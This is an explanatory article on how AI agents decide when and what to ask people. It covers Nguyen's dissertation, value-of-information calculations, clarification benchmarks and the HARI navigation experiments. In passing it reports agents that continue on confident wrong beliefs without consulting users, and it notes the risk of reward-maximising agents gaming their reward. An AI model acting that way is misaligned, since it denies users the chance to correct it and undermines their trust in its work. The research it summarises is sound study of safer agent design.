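# Rational communication between people and AI agents: asking for help, giving help, and what both mean for safety

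## Where the proposal comes from and the ideas it uses

Rational communication between people and AI agents is an approach to designing AI systems that act on someone's behalf. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for example by using software tools or moving a robot. Researchers who follow the approach want agents to decide what to ask and say by weighing the expected benefit to later decisions against the time and effort the exchange takes. They also want rich exchanges that can include descriptions, reasons and specific doubts, whereas much of AI training has relied on scores, labels and yes-or-no approvals. They expect such agents to be both more useful and safer, though the usefulness is much easier to demonstrate.

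The computer scientist Khanh Nguyen (2022), in *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents*, his doctoral dissertation, gives the example of a home robot that has to find a newly bought rice cooker. Nothing in its training has prepared it for rice cookers, but it can find its way to familiar landmarks such as a kitchen or a sink. If it works in silence, it can search room by room and stop at some plausible object, or it can give up. If it asks "where is the rice cooker?" and a resident answers that it is in the kitchen, near the sink, the robot has an errand it can carry out. Nobody had to collect new data or retrain it. (It still has to work out which of the things by the sink is a rice cooker. In Nguyen's experiments the robot only has to reach the right spot.)

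### The errand in more formal terms

Part of the robot's difficulty is partial observation, which means it has to act while seeing only one corner of the house at a time. It chooses each action using a policy, a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. In a slightly simplified version of Nguyen's notation, the policy is π(a | b, d), the probability of taking action a given b and d, where b summarizes everything observed so far and d describes the goal. The goal itself is a particular spot the resident has in mind, which the robot knows only through the words in that description.

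Help can therefore improve b, as with "You are in the living room, next to a couch," or replace d with something better, as with "in the kitchen, near the sink." Both kinds of help give the policy better inputs without changing the policy itself.

A true answer doesn't always help. Linguists use the term "common ground" for the knowledge and meanings that both sides share and can rely on when they communicate. Nguyen gives it a narrower, mathematical definition. He assumes the helper has the best possible policy, π*, and counts a pair (b, d) as common ground when π and π* would choose the same actions from it. A good answer moves the robot from a pair outside the common ground, such as the one with "rice cooker", to a pair inside it, such as the one with "kitchen, near the sink". An answer like "where we kept the old one" may be accurate and still leave the robot outside the common ground.

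Nguyen splits the agent's side of the exchange into two problems. The speaker problem is to work out what to ask or say, and the listener problem is to turn an answer into better actions. An agent can do well at one and badly at the other. One of Nguyen's examples suggests that listening can be as hard as speaking. A robot brings someone tea and is told, "I don't like hot tea. Bring me some ice!" In nine words, the person describes what the robot made, judges it a partial failure and corrects it. Nguyen acknowledges that his methods handle much more restricted language than this.

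### Nguyen's argument

The dissertation opens with a general case for studying human-AI communication, and Nguyen published nearly the same case in a 2023 essay, *Why is human-AI communication an important research topic?*. It starts from people's need for agents that are helpful and safe. A helpful agent has to infer what its users want from what they say. A safe agent has to let them predict and regulate its behaviour, which means telling them what it is unsure of and consulting them before difficult choices. Nguyen then argues that the standard way of building agents produces neither ability because of how the agents are trained and tested.

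Training mostly uses two methods. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical score, or reward, and adjusts its policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In imitation learning, it copies actions that a teacher has demonstrated or labelled. Developers can collect or simulate both kinds of signal in very large quantities, and Nguyen grants that this works well for giving agents their basic knowledge. He sees a problem afterwards, when an ordinary user wants to teach an agent something personal or abstract. A score carries very little information. In machine translation, a sentence of twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs, and a rating grades only one of them without showing where the mistake is. Demonstrations carry more information, but the teacher has to master the agent's own set of actions. A person who wanted a robot to put the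 plates down more gently would have to be able to operate its arm, although they could explain what they wanted in one sentence of English.

The complaint about testing seems to me the stronger one, so it deserves spelling out.

Developers freeze the finished agent, set it tasks it has not met before, and let it run alone until it stops or runs out of time or computing budget. They then deploy whichever agent has the highest success rate. Suppose a bold agent completes 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20 without warning, while a cautious agent completes 75 and recognises that it cannot do the other 25. The bold agent scores higher on the usual test, but in a house where somebody can answer questions, the cautious one may well finish more of the errands, and it does less damage on the rest. Since developers can raise the test score without the agent ever talking to anyone, Nguyen concludes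 that communication skills will not appear as a by-product and that developers have to train and test for them.

The argument doesn't depend on any particular disaster, and the ones Nguyen cites fit it poorly. One is a set of commercial systems that guessed people's gender from photographs and did worst on darker-skinned women. Better training data would have helped more than conversation with users. Another is Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which talked to the public all day and picked up their abusive language because it had no way to judge what they said. Nguyen also argues that agents built to work alongside people would reduce the unemployment that full automation could cause. That may be true, but an agent that asks good questions can also replace a worker.

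In Nguyen's experiments, which took place in simulated houses, a navigation agent that could ask for information succeeded far more often than the same agent on its own. The people in those experiments were simulated too, and Nguyen describes them as rudimentary, perfectly cooperative and perfectly rational. He didn't use real people because running hundreds of thousands of trials with them costs more than most university groups can pay, and because half-finished agents can be risky to be around. There is also a theoretical obstacle. An agent that receives a reward has the obvious objective of getting more of it, but nobody knows what single objective an agent should pursue when someone tells it something.

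The safety half of the argument has a gap that better conversation does not close. An agent consults someone only about the mistakes it sees coming. Nguyen points out that asking whenever uncertainty passes some threshold is unreliable if the agent is miscalibrated, that is, if its estimated probabilities do not match how often things actually happen. A robot that is 99% sure the bread maker is a rice cooker will not ask. (For mistakes that nobody can undo, there are proofs about when asking is enough, under assumptions of their own.)

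On a later home page, Nguyễn, as he spells his name there, divides the programme into two skills and an incentive. The listening skill is learning from natural human feedback, and the speaking skill is identifying what the agent does and does not know and sharing that with people. The incentive is whatever drives the agent to communicate efficiently and effectively, since an agent may be able to ask a good question but have no reason to. Under incentive, he lists agents that become easier to teach the more someone talks to them, and a critique of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's ratings. He wants agents to align with reality as well as with the person they serve. On an earlier version of the page, from his time at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, he wrote more bluntly that he wanted agents that people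 can easily control.

### Three meanings of "rational"

Nguyen does not use the term "rational communication" in titles. In *New Frameworks for Human-AI Communication*, a talk from the year of the dissertation, Nguyen (2022) spoke of agents that communicate "naturally and effectively". The term "rational communication" predates Nguyen's work and comes from research on software agents that interact with one another. It has acquired several meanings, which are easy to confuse.

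One meaning of rational communication is that a message is worth the effort of sending it. *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2001) treats sending a message like any other action. The message's value is the expected payoff of the speaker's best action after the message, minus that of its best action before. If two agents are assembling a bicycle, it is useful for one to tell the other where the front wheel is. Announcing the temperature of Alpha Centauri has no value, even if the information is new, because neither agent will do anything differently.

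In their main example, robots R1 and R2 gather observations from two points, P1, worth 2, and P2, worth 4. R1 tries to maximize the team's total minus a penalty for its own travel, which is 1 for going to P1 and 2 for going to P2. Trees probably hide P2 from R2, so R1 puts the probability that R2 will stay where it is at 0.9. If R1 keeps quiet, its best plan is to go to P2 itself, for 4 − 2 = 2. If it tells R2 about P2, R2 will go there and R1 can take P1, for 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The message is therefore worth 3, provided that R2 understands and believes it, and R1 should send it if the penalty for sending is less than 3. A later paper on teams of agents, *A principled information valuation for communications during multi-agent coordination*, uses "rational" in the same way, to mean that an agent should be able to calculate the value of communication when communicating carries a penalty.

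Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee did not assume that their agents shared goals. A selfish agent may decline to answer a question, because another agent's wish to know the answer is not in itself a reason to reveal it.

In cognitive science, "rational" more often describes a speaker who adapts to how the listener will interpret the words. Nguyen's dissertation gives the example of a professor who says "I'll be presenting a talk about human communication." This means no if a student has just proposed a call at that hour, but yes if the student has asked whether the professor is speaking at a workshop. The best-known model of such reasoning is the Rational Speech Acts framework, which *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes as a rational choice between possible utterances, each with its own utility.

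A toy case shows how the model works. Two pots stand by the sink, one with a lid, and the speaker is equally likely to want either. She can say "the pot" or "the pot with the lid". A literal listener who hears "the pot" gives each pot a probability of 1/2. The speaker chooses each phrase in proportion to the probability that this listener would pick the pot she wants. If she wants the lidded pot, the short phrase works half the time and the long one always works, so she uses the short phrase with probability 1/3. If she wants the plain pot, she always uses the short phrase, because the long one would never work. A listener who reasons about this speaker hears "the pot" and gives the plain one a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4. This listener learns more from the phrase than the literal listener does, by considering that a speaker who wanted the lidded pot would more likely have said "the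 pot with the lid".

In the remaining sense of the word, two parties who share a goal are rational if they follow the best joint plan for reaching it. The standard model is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016. The person knows what counts as success, the machine does not, and both want the person to succeed. The best plan may require the person to do something inefficient because it is informative, such as walking the robot slowly to the sink and pointing. *cs6101 raci fall 2025* (2025), the syllabus of a reading seminar on cooperative intelligence, extends the idea to teaching, teamwork and negotiation, with both people and AI modelled as approximately rational.

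The meanings differ even on the rice cooker errand. Asking may be well worth the interruption, but a robot that asks "do you know where the rice cooker is?" and takes "yes" for a complete answer has interrupted the resident for nothing. And if the resident knows that the robot has never seen a rice cooker, the best joint plan may be for her to mention the sink when she gives the order, so that the robot doesn't need to ask. That plan requires her to do her part, whereas weighing the benefit of a question against the interruption does not. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two ideas for present-day language agents. It starts from Rational Speech Acts and arrives at the rule that an agent should ask only when the expected improvement in the outcome justifies the user's time and effort.

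### What has changed since 2023

When Nguyen wrote, getting an agent to take part in a useful exchange in the middle of a task was itself a research problem. Agents now run on language models that converse fluently, and a user can interrupt, explain or complain in ordinary words. The main difficulty may therefore have shifted from making communication possible to judging when to speak and what to say.

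The design of *A2H* (2026), a protocol for agents that need to contact a person, suggests that the difficulty now lies more in deciding when to ask than in what the request contains. At each point the agent continues, halts or requests a human. It makes a request when its confidence in the next action falls below a fixed threshold, when the action is irreversible (such as deleting a database or transferring funds), or when it is stuck in a loop or has run out of steps. The request includes a reason, the context and what the person needs to do, but the rules for deciding when to send it are crude by comparison. Dong and colleagues object to confidence thresholds in general, because someone has to tune them by hand for each task and they ignore how harmful a wrong action would be. The protocol's separate rule for irreversible actions partly answers this objection, but only for actions that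 somebody thought to flag in advance.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), by the company Scale AI, tests this more directly. Its researchers gave agents programming and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, which the agents could discover only as they worked. The models can do these tasks well when they have complete information, and they were free to ask for help. Yet when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, none of the frontier models in that April 2026 evaluation recovered more than a fraction of their full-information performance. Some never noticed the gap and continued with a confident wrong belief, as in the bread maker example.

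"Judgement" is a loose word for what is missing. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements: the format of a message can preserve the necessary information, the sender picks out the relevant part, and the recipient uses it correctly. Ordinary language meets the first requirement for most household errands. The other two are close to Nguyen's speaker and listener problems, and a fluent agent can still fail at either. However, the paper studies agents that share information with each other, not with a resident who may be tired or in a hurry.

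Nguyen's complaint about testing still largely holds. Dong and colleagues find that prominent benchmarks assume the user's first instruction is complete and unambiguous, although HiL-Bench, for example, now gives credit for asking. His complaint about training looks weaker. As Nguyen himself notes, his 2017 work on learning from noisy ratings was followed by the studies that led to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made training on human feedback popular. Much of today's conversational ability thus came from the kind of narrow feedback he criticised. In the HiL-Bench study, a numerical reward for asking well also taught a mid-sized model when to ask and improved its questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to another.

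## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee valued a message by comparing the speaker's best action after sending it with the speaker's best action before. An agent can value a clarifying question in the same way, except that it has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer, so it must average the value over the answers it might get.

Suppose an agent is unsure which of several things a person means. Write b(θ) for the probability it gives to reading θ, and U(θ, a) for how good action a is if θ is the right reading. If the agent acts at once, its best action is worth

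V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

An answer y to question q changes the probabilities from b to b_y, and the best action is then worth V(b_y). The value of information is the average of V(b_y) over the possible answers, minus what the agent could get by acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent should ask a question q if its value of information, VoI(q), is greater than c, the demand on the person's time and patience. This demand rises if several agents need the same person's attention. The rule comes from 1960s decision theory.

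Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of a question can't fall below zero, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The value is zero when the same action would be best whatever the person said. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also takes permission into account, so an answer from which the agent learns nothing about what the person wants may still be worth having if it authorises an action.

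Even important information isn't worth asking for if it wouldn't change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candy maker with out-of-date records. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so an agent planning production loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe.

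### A worked example

A person tells an agent to send a draft to Sam, but there are two Sams in the address book, her colleague and her client. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the colleague and 0.3 to the client. Sending the draft to the right Sam has a utility of 10. Because the draft is confidential, sending it to the wrong Sam has a utility of -20.

If the agent sends it to the colleague now, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Sending it to the client would be worth −11. If the agent asks and gets a perfect answer, it gets 10 for certain. The question is therefore worth 9, and the agent should ask unless the interruption would subtract more than that.

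Now suppose the draft is harmless and the agent can forward it to the other Sam a minute later, so a wrong choice is still worth 8. The agent is as uncertain as before, but acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the question is worth only 0.6.

People also make mistakes when they answer. In the example of the confidential draft, a person in a hurry might name the right Sam only nine times in ten. If she says "my colleague", the agent becomes about 95% sure of the colleague, and if she says "the client", about 79% sure of the client. Either way, the agent does best to follow her answer. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 1 if it acts without asking, so the question is worth 6. If she is right only seven times in ten, the question is worth nothing, because hearing "the client" would leave the agent at fifty-fifty, with no reason to switch from the colleague.

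The value of asking again depends on her first answer. If she names the colleague, a second question of the same reliability is worth nothing, because the colleague would still be the better choice even if her second answer contradicted the first. If she names the client, a second question is worth about 3.2, assuming that errors in her two answers are independent.

### Getting the numbers from a language model

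Dong and colleagues get most of these numbers from the language model itself. At each turn, they prompt the model to assign probabilities to a list of candidate readings, such as fifteen diseases a patient might have. The model also drafts a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so that each has only a few possible answers. For each question, it predicts what the person would reply under each reading. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the readings gives the probability of each reply. The model then assumes each reply in turn and re-estimates the probabilities of the readings, whereas the textbook method would update them with Bayes' rule. The program computes the net value of each question, asks the best one if its value is positive, and otherwise acts.

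The experimenters set the utilities in the two guessing games. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, and diagnosing a patient, in a game that used real conversations between doctors and patients, earned 10. In the third task, the agent predicted which of three flights a traveller would choose after seeing five earlier choices. The fourth task was online shopping with vague requests like "buy a t-shirt". Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that never asked questions, always asked a fixed number, were told to ask when they judged it necessary, or kept asking until their stated confidence passed a threshold.

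Two games show why the stakes matter. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both. In the animal game, the value method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although the model was only 55% confident. A threshold method that waits for 90% confidence would have continued to the seventeenth question. In the medical game, the model was 90% confident after nine questions that the diagnosis was irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. The threshold method would have stopped there, but the value method continued to the thirteenth question and correctly diagnosed constipation.

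Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, by as much as 1.36 utility points. That lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a mixture of the two guessing games at a question cost of 0.05, where the value method scored 5.01 and the best rival, which always asked five questions, scored 3.65. Judging by the arithmetic, each score covers ten animal games and one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20. The abstract describes this as a high-cost setting, but the method lost at the two higher costs tested, 0.10 and 0.20. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that asks only when it expects to gain more than the question costs should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks if its estimates are accurate, so the model probably overrated its own questions. Elsewhere, the paper gives a lead of only 0.26 for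 the same model, games and cost, over the agent that asked when it judged it necessary.

The value method deserves credit for needing no tuning by hand. For the rival methods, the experimenters tried nine settings and compared the value method with the best one.

### Value and information gain

Many methods leave out utilities and choose the question that should remove the most uncertainty. The usual measure is expected information gain, counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about which Sam to write to is 0.88 bits. A perfect answer removes all of it both when the draft is confidential and the question is worth 9, and when the draft is harmless and the question is worth 0.6. The gain can also be positive when the question is worth 0, because asking the person who is right seven times in ten still removes a tenth of a bit.

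*CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a query before and after a simulated clarification, then selects the question that most reduces the spread of their answers.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested how far information gain gets an agent in the game of Battleship. A "captain", who can't see the ships, may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots, and a "spotter", who sees the whole board, answers. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and ε the probability that the spotter gets it wrong, the expected gain is

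H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability x. The first term is the uncertainty about what the spotter will say, and the second is the part that comes from the spotter's mistakes. The best question is one that is equally likely to get a yes or a no. With an error rate of one in ten, it yields 0.53 bits.

The researchers had language models draft up to ten questions and ask the one with the highest gain. This nearly eliminated pointless questions, which had made up 18.5% of those asked by Llama 4 Scout, a small model. But shot accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03 for both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o. The models got better answers but failed to use them, which is Nguyen's listener problem. When a program also worked out the most probable ship positions from the answers and decided when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from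 0.37 to 0.76, and it beat the human players in 82% of comparisons.

That program uses a simplified version of the value rule to decide whether to ask. It finds the question with the highest information gain, then asks it only if the best shot after the answer would have a higher chance of hitting than the best shot now, even after discounting that later chance by 5% for the delay. On its own, Llama 4 Scout tended to use all 15 questions at the start. Human players and GPT-5 asked about eight questions and saved some for later.

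Information gain can also serve as a reward in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to ask questions on behalf of agents that handle retail and airline requests with software tools. The model was rewarded according to how much the user's answer raised the probability it gave to the wording of the user's true goal. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. Success peaked at a moderate limit on the number of questions and levelled off or fell at higher limits, perhaps because the extra dialogue distracted the agent. The reward doesn't account for stakes, so a question about a gift message gets the same reward as one about a refund if both make the goal's wording equally easier to predict.

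*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing value of information with information gain. It tested a value-based agent and a version of that agent that pursued information gain instead, using the same ambiguous questions. The information-gain version was about as accurate, perhaps slightly more so, but with GPT-5.4-mini the uncertainty-based methods asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as the value-based agent. Information gain therefore seems a reasonable way to choose between questions when all mistakes are about equally serious, but a poor way to decide when to stop asking.

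Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also considered the case where a person can correct the agent afterwards. If a mistake is easy to fix, acting and waiting for a complaint may work as well as asking, as with the harmless draft. Their agent adjusted to this on its own. In tests with a small Llama model, its total number of questions and corrections fell when the simulated user could object to an answer, while the total rose for every other method.

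### When the answer arrives

The value of an answer also depends on when the agent gets it. If an agent spends thirty steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, it has to throw much of the work away. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this value. If C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing fact, then learning the fact at time t is worth at most 1 − C(t) times what it would have been worth at the start.

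To measure the effect, they did not let the agent choose when to ask. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 task variants and supplied it later in a user message, after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the steps the agent needed when it had full instructions. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

The clearest results come from short tasks with software tools. When agents weren't told the goal at the start, they solved 78% of the tasks if they learned it a tenth of the way through, but only 50% if they learned it at 30%. Agents that learned it at 70% or later did about as well as those that never learned it (40%). When agents were missing an input, such as which data source to use, the success rate fell more gradually, from 46% if they learned it a tenth of the way through to 36% if they learned it halfway, compared with 33% if they never did.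 Agents can often find an input by looking around, but they can't find out what somebody wants that way.

The paper's figures don't support the abstract's stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The claim holds for clarifications about inputs in the short tasks, where agents that got the answer 90% of the way through solved a quarter of the tasks. In software repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71%, compared with 46% for those that never learned it, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite. On a third set of tasks, modelled on office work, agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made little visible difference.

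The basic rule compares asking now with acting now and leaves out the option of asking later. This omission matters little when the agent is unsure about the goal, because waiting rarely helps. When it is unsure about an input, it may do better to look first and ask only if it finds nothing. When three models were free to ask questions as they worked, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

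### Who loses when the agent guesses

An agent that knows little about a user must base its probabilities on people in general. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) studied how this affects users with unusual preferences. In their model, each user has several yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though individuals may differ from their group on any preference. The agent can ask about some preferences and must guess the rest. Being asked a question is as bad for the user as a wrong guess.

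Take a simple case with three preferences, where nine users in ten want "yes" on all of them and the tenth wants "no" on all of them. If the agent guesses, nine users score 3 and the tenth scores 0, an average of 2.7. A single question would reveal the user's group and give everyone 2. An agent that maximises the average therefore doesn't ask, and the tenth user gets everything wrong every time. (With more than ten preferences, asking would raise the average as well.)

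Better probabilities wouldn't help that user, since the agent's are already correct. The harm comes from averaging over people, and a designer who wants to avoid it has to give extra weight to those who do worst. Park and colleagues tried this with the sushi preferences of 5,000 people, counting each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. To maximise average utility, the agent should ask about four of the ten kinds of sushi. With a strong aversion to inequality it should ask about nine, and with a still stronger one, all ten. In the theoretical model, however, extreme aversion to inequality can bring the best number back down to zero. The model also assumes that questions are equally burdensome for everyone, although each one takes more effort for someone who struggles with the language or the screen.

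### Where the calculation goes wrong

Overconfidence can also stop an agent from asking under this rule, as it stopped the robot with the bread maker. If the agent gives the colleague a probability of 0.99 when 0.7 would be right, it values the question about the confidential draft at 0.3 instead of 9. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases, where mistakes matter more.

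Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every test. On average, its stated confidence exceeded its success rate by 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the test. Those figures measure confidence in completing a task, which mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure because a shop has forty similar shirts or because the customer never mentioned a size, but only the missing size is a reason to ask.

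Matsnev therefore had models report the two doubts separately, and required them to ask whenever their doubt about the request reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the test requests had details missing. Across five models, this method distinguished incomplete requests from complete ones much better than a single confidence figure did. The average task success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, which Matsnev attributes to the extra instructions, though a difference that small could be chance. Reporting the doubts separately makes clearer what the agent is unsure about, but a fixed threshold still doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

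Wrong utilities do as much damage as wrong probabilities. An agent that mistakes the confidential draft for a harmless one will value the question at 0.6, even if its probabilities are accurate. Outside experiments, people rarely say how bad each mistake would be or how many points a minute of their attention is worth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model score each possible action under each reading of the request. This worked well in their tests. In household tasks, the agent satisfied more of the user's hidden preferences than a specially trained agent did, with roughly a fifth as many questions. However, the users were simulated, and another language model judged the answers to the ambiguous questions. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) asks people directly about their preferences and chooses each question based on their earlier answers. In simulated investment decisions, this led to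 better recommendations after only a few questions, though those questions also take up the person's time.

Looking only one question ahead causes a different kind of error. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, an agent plans rides for two vehicles, and its records leave out a rule that no passenger may travel for more than 25 minutes. Learning the rule wouldn't improve the plan if the agent knew only what was in those records, but it matters a good deal once the agent knows the day's other changes. An agent that values questions one at a time may therefore never ask about the rule.

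The hardest case is when an agent should have a doubt but doesn't. V(b) sums only over readings the agent has thought of, so a question about anything else appears to be worth nothing. More thinking doesn't reliably help. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary agents running on GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, the agents asked fewer questions, apparently because they put the extra effort into polishing an answer.

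Tang and colleagues tested whether agents look for the facts that matter. Each of their 43 planning tasks hides several facts from the agent, and a solver computes how much each hidden fact could affect the plan. Many of the important facts have a twin that sounds just as important but doesn't affect the plan. In the ride-planning task, for example, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, which affects the best plan, and vehicle 2 by 10:40, which doesn't. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the twins before submitting a first plan. This slight preference disappeared on the largest set of tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly eleven questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. The test is stricter than most workplaces because the simulated staff answer only questions about specific things. A real dispatcher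 asked "is there anything else I should know?" might well mention vehicle 1's deadline.

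## Choosing what to ask and using the answer

To calculate the value of a question, an agent has to list the possible answers and estimate how likely each one is, which a robot lost in an unfamiliar house can rarely do. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2022) introduces Human-Assisted Reinforced Interaction (HARI), in which the agent instead learns by trial and error which kind of help improves its results in which situation. The rice cooker errand is the paper's running example.

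HARI uses two policies. The execution policy chooses where to walk. The researchers train it first and then freeze it. The intention policy decides at each step whether to follow the execution policy or get help. It has five choices:

- Ask about the current state. The assistant describes where the agent is.
- Ask about the goal. The assistant describes the place the agent has to reach.
- Ask for a subgoal. The assistant describes an easier place to reach on the way.
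- Act. The agent makes the move that the execution policy rates highest.
- Finish. The agent declares that it has reached the goal it is working on.

The assistant can answer in any form that the execution policy accepts as input, so developers can allow more kinds of answers by training that policy to understand them.

### One errand and what it costs

An agent that accepts a subgoal still has to remember its original goal, the rice cooker, so it keeps its goals in a stack, a list where it can add or remove only the top item. It always works on the top goal.

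At the start, the stack holds only the rice cooker. The agent asks about the goal and learns that the cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink. This answer changes the description of the top item, so the stack still holds one goal. Later, the agent doesn't recognise the room, so it asks where it is and learns that it is in the living room, next to a couch. This leaves the stack unchanged. Then it gets stuck and asks for a subgoal. The assistant tells it to find the statue in the hallway, and the agent adds the statue to the stack, above the rice cooker. When the agent judges that it has reached the statue, it chooses "finish", which removes the statue from the stack and makes the rice cooker the top item again. When it next chooses "finish", the stack is empty and the errand ends, even if the agent is in the wrong place.

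The agent learns to minimize its total penalty. Each request and each move adds 0.01, and finishing a subgoal adds nothing. Finishing the main goal adds the number of moves that still separate the agent from the right spot. An agent that makes eleven moves and five requests gets a penalty of 0.16 if it stops at the right spot and 1.16 if it stops one move away. Stopping one move away is therefore as bad as making a hundred extra requests, and few people would give being interrupted so little weight. The limit of 30 steps per errand probably restrains the agent's requests more than the penalty for them does.

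With these costs alone, the agent would find out how well it had done only at the end. The researchers therefore add feedback at every step. If c_t is the cost of step t, and Φ_t is the agent's distance from the goal it is working on before that step, the agent pays

c_t + Φ_{t+1} − Φ_t.

The agent's penalty is smaller when it moves closer to its goal and larger when it moves away. Over a whole errand, the distances cancel except for the starting one, which the agent can't change, so the best policy stays the same.

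Nguyen and colleagues also varied the penalty for each action. At 0.5 per action, the agent learned to finish immediately and failed every errand. As the penalty fell, it asked for more subgoals and did better, especially in new houses. However, they always changed the penalties for asking and moving together, so we can't tell from these tests what the agent would do if asking for a person's attention were penalized much more than moving.

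### Learning to ask without copying people

Many systems learn to ask questions by imitating questions that people have asked. Nguyen and colleagues object that people ask about what they themselves don't know. An agent that copies them may sound natural without learning what information it lacks. Someone standing next to a couch has no reason to ask what is beside her, but a robot with poor vision may need to. In the conference talk on the paper, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé illustrated this with a robot that asks "What are these objects?" and a person who replies that she never asks that.

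HARI's intention policy receives the execution policy's internal state and its probabilities for the next move, so it can detect when the execution policy is uncertain which of several directions to take. It then learns through reinforcement learning which requests tend to help in that situation.

The argument is plausible, but the HARI experiments didn't include an agent that copied people's questions, so they don't show how much worse such an agent would have done. Nguyen's two earlier navigation systems did learn by imitation, though they imitated a program that could see the whole map.

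In the earlier one, called VNLA, the agent could only send a general call for help. Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, wrote rules for when it should have called, for example when it had strayed too far from the shortest path, stayed in one place too long, or given nearly equal probabilities to all its moves. An advisor replied with the next few moves, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". In new houses, the agent found the object 34.5% of the time, compared with 6.4% without help and 25.1% when it called at random moments. Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning* explains that the agent was limited to a fixed number of requests because help raises its success rate, so it would otherwise learn to ask at every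 step.

The researchers preferred imitation at the time because it needs fewer trials than reinforcement learning. They also thought it safer, since an agent that maximises a reward may find unintended ways to get it.

*Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) describes the next system, HANNA, which had helpers only in certain parts of the house. Each helper knew only some routes and might send the agent just part of the way. The helpers' instructions were sentences people had written for an earlier dataset, each paired with a picture of the place to look for. The program that taught the agent when to ask gave its feedback after the errand was over, because by then it was clear whether the agent had been lost or was about to find its own way. In new houses, the agent succeeded 45.4% of the time, compared with 8.1% without help and 29.9% with the pictures alone, so the written directions made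 a large difference.

The objection to copying people doesn't apply to the teaching programs in VNLA and HANNA, because those programs took the agent's confusion into account. HARI went further by letting the agent choose what kind of help to ask for, and it would be hard to write rules for the best choice at every moment.

### What the simulated houses showed

Nguyen and colleagues tested HARI on layout graphs made from scans of real houses. Each node of a graph is a place to stand, and the agent moves between neighbouring nodes. It had to stop at the exact node the simulated person had in mind, even if another object in the house also matched the request.

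The agent first trained with full descriptions, which named the room and listed up to 20 nearby objects. The researchers then degraded its perception to imitate a robot that leaves a simulator for a real home. It could no longer identify the room, and it could recognise only the 100 most common of about 1,000 kinds of object. The simulated assistant supplied the full description on request. A subgoal lay about halfway to the goal and at most three moves away. The rice cooker example uses sentences, but the descriptions in the experiment were lists of features such as an object's name, distance and direction, so the experiment did not test whether the agent understood English.

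The table shows the percentage of errands that ended at the right spot. In the first two columns, the agent had seen the house in training.

| Agent | New starting room | New object | New house |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.4 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| Full description of the goal and of every place on the way | 97.8 | 81.7 | 9.4 |
| Same average number of each request, at random moments | 78.8 | 68.5 | 12.7 |
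| Learned requests | 85.8 | 78.2 | 19.8 |
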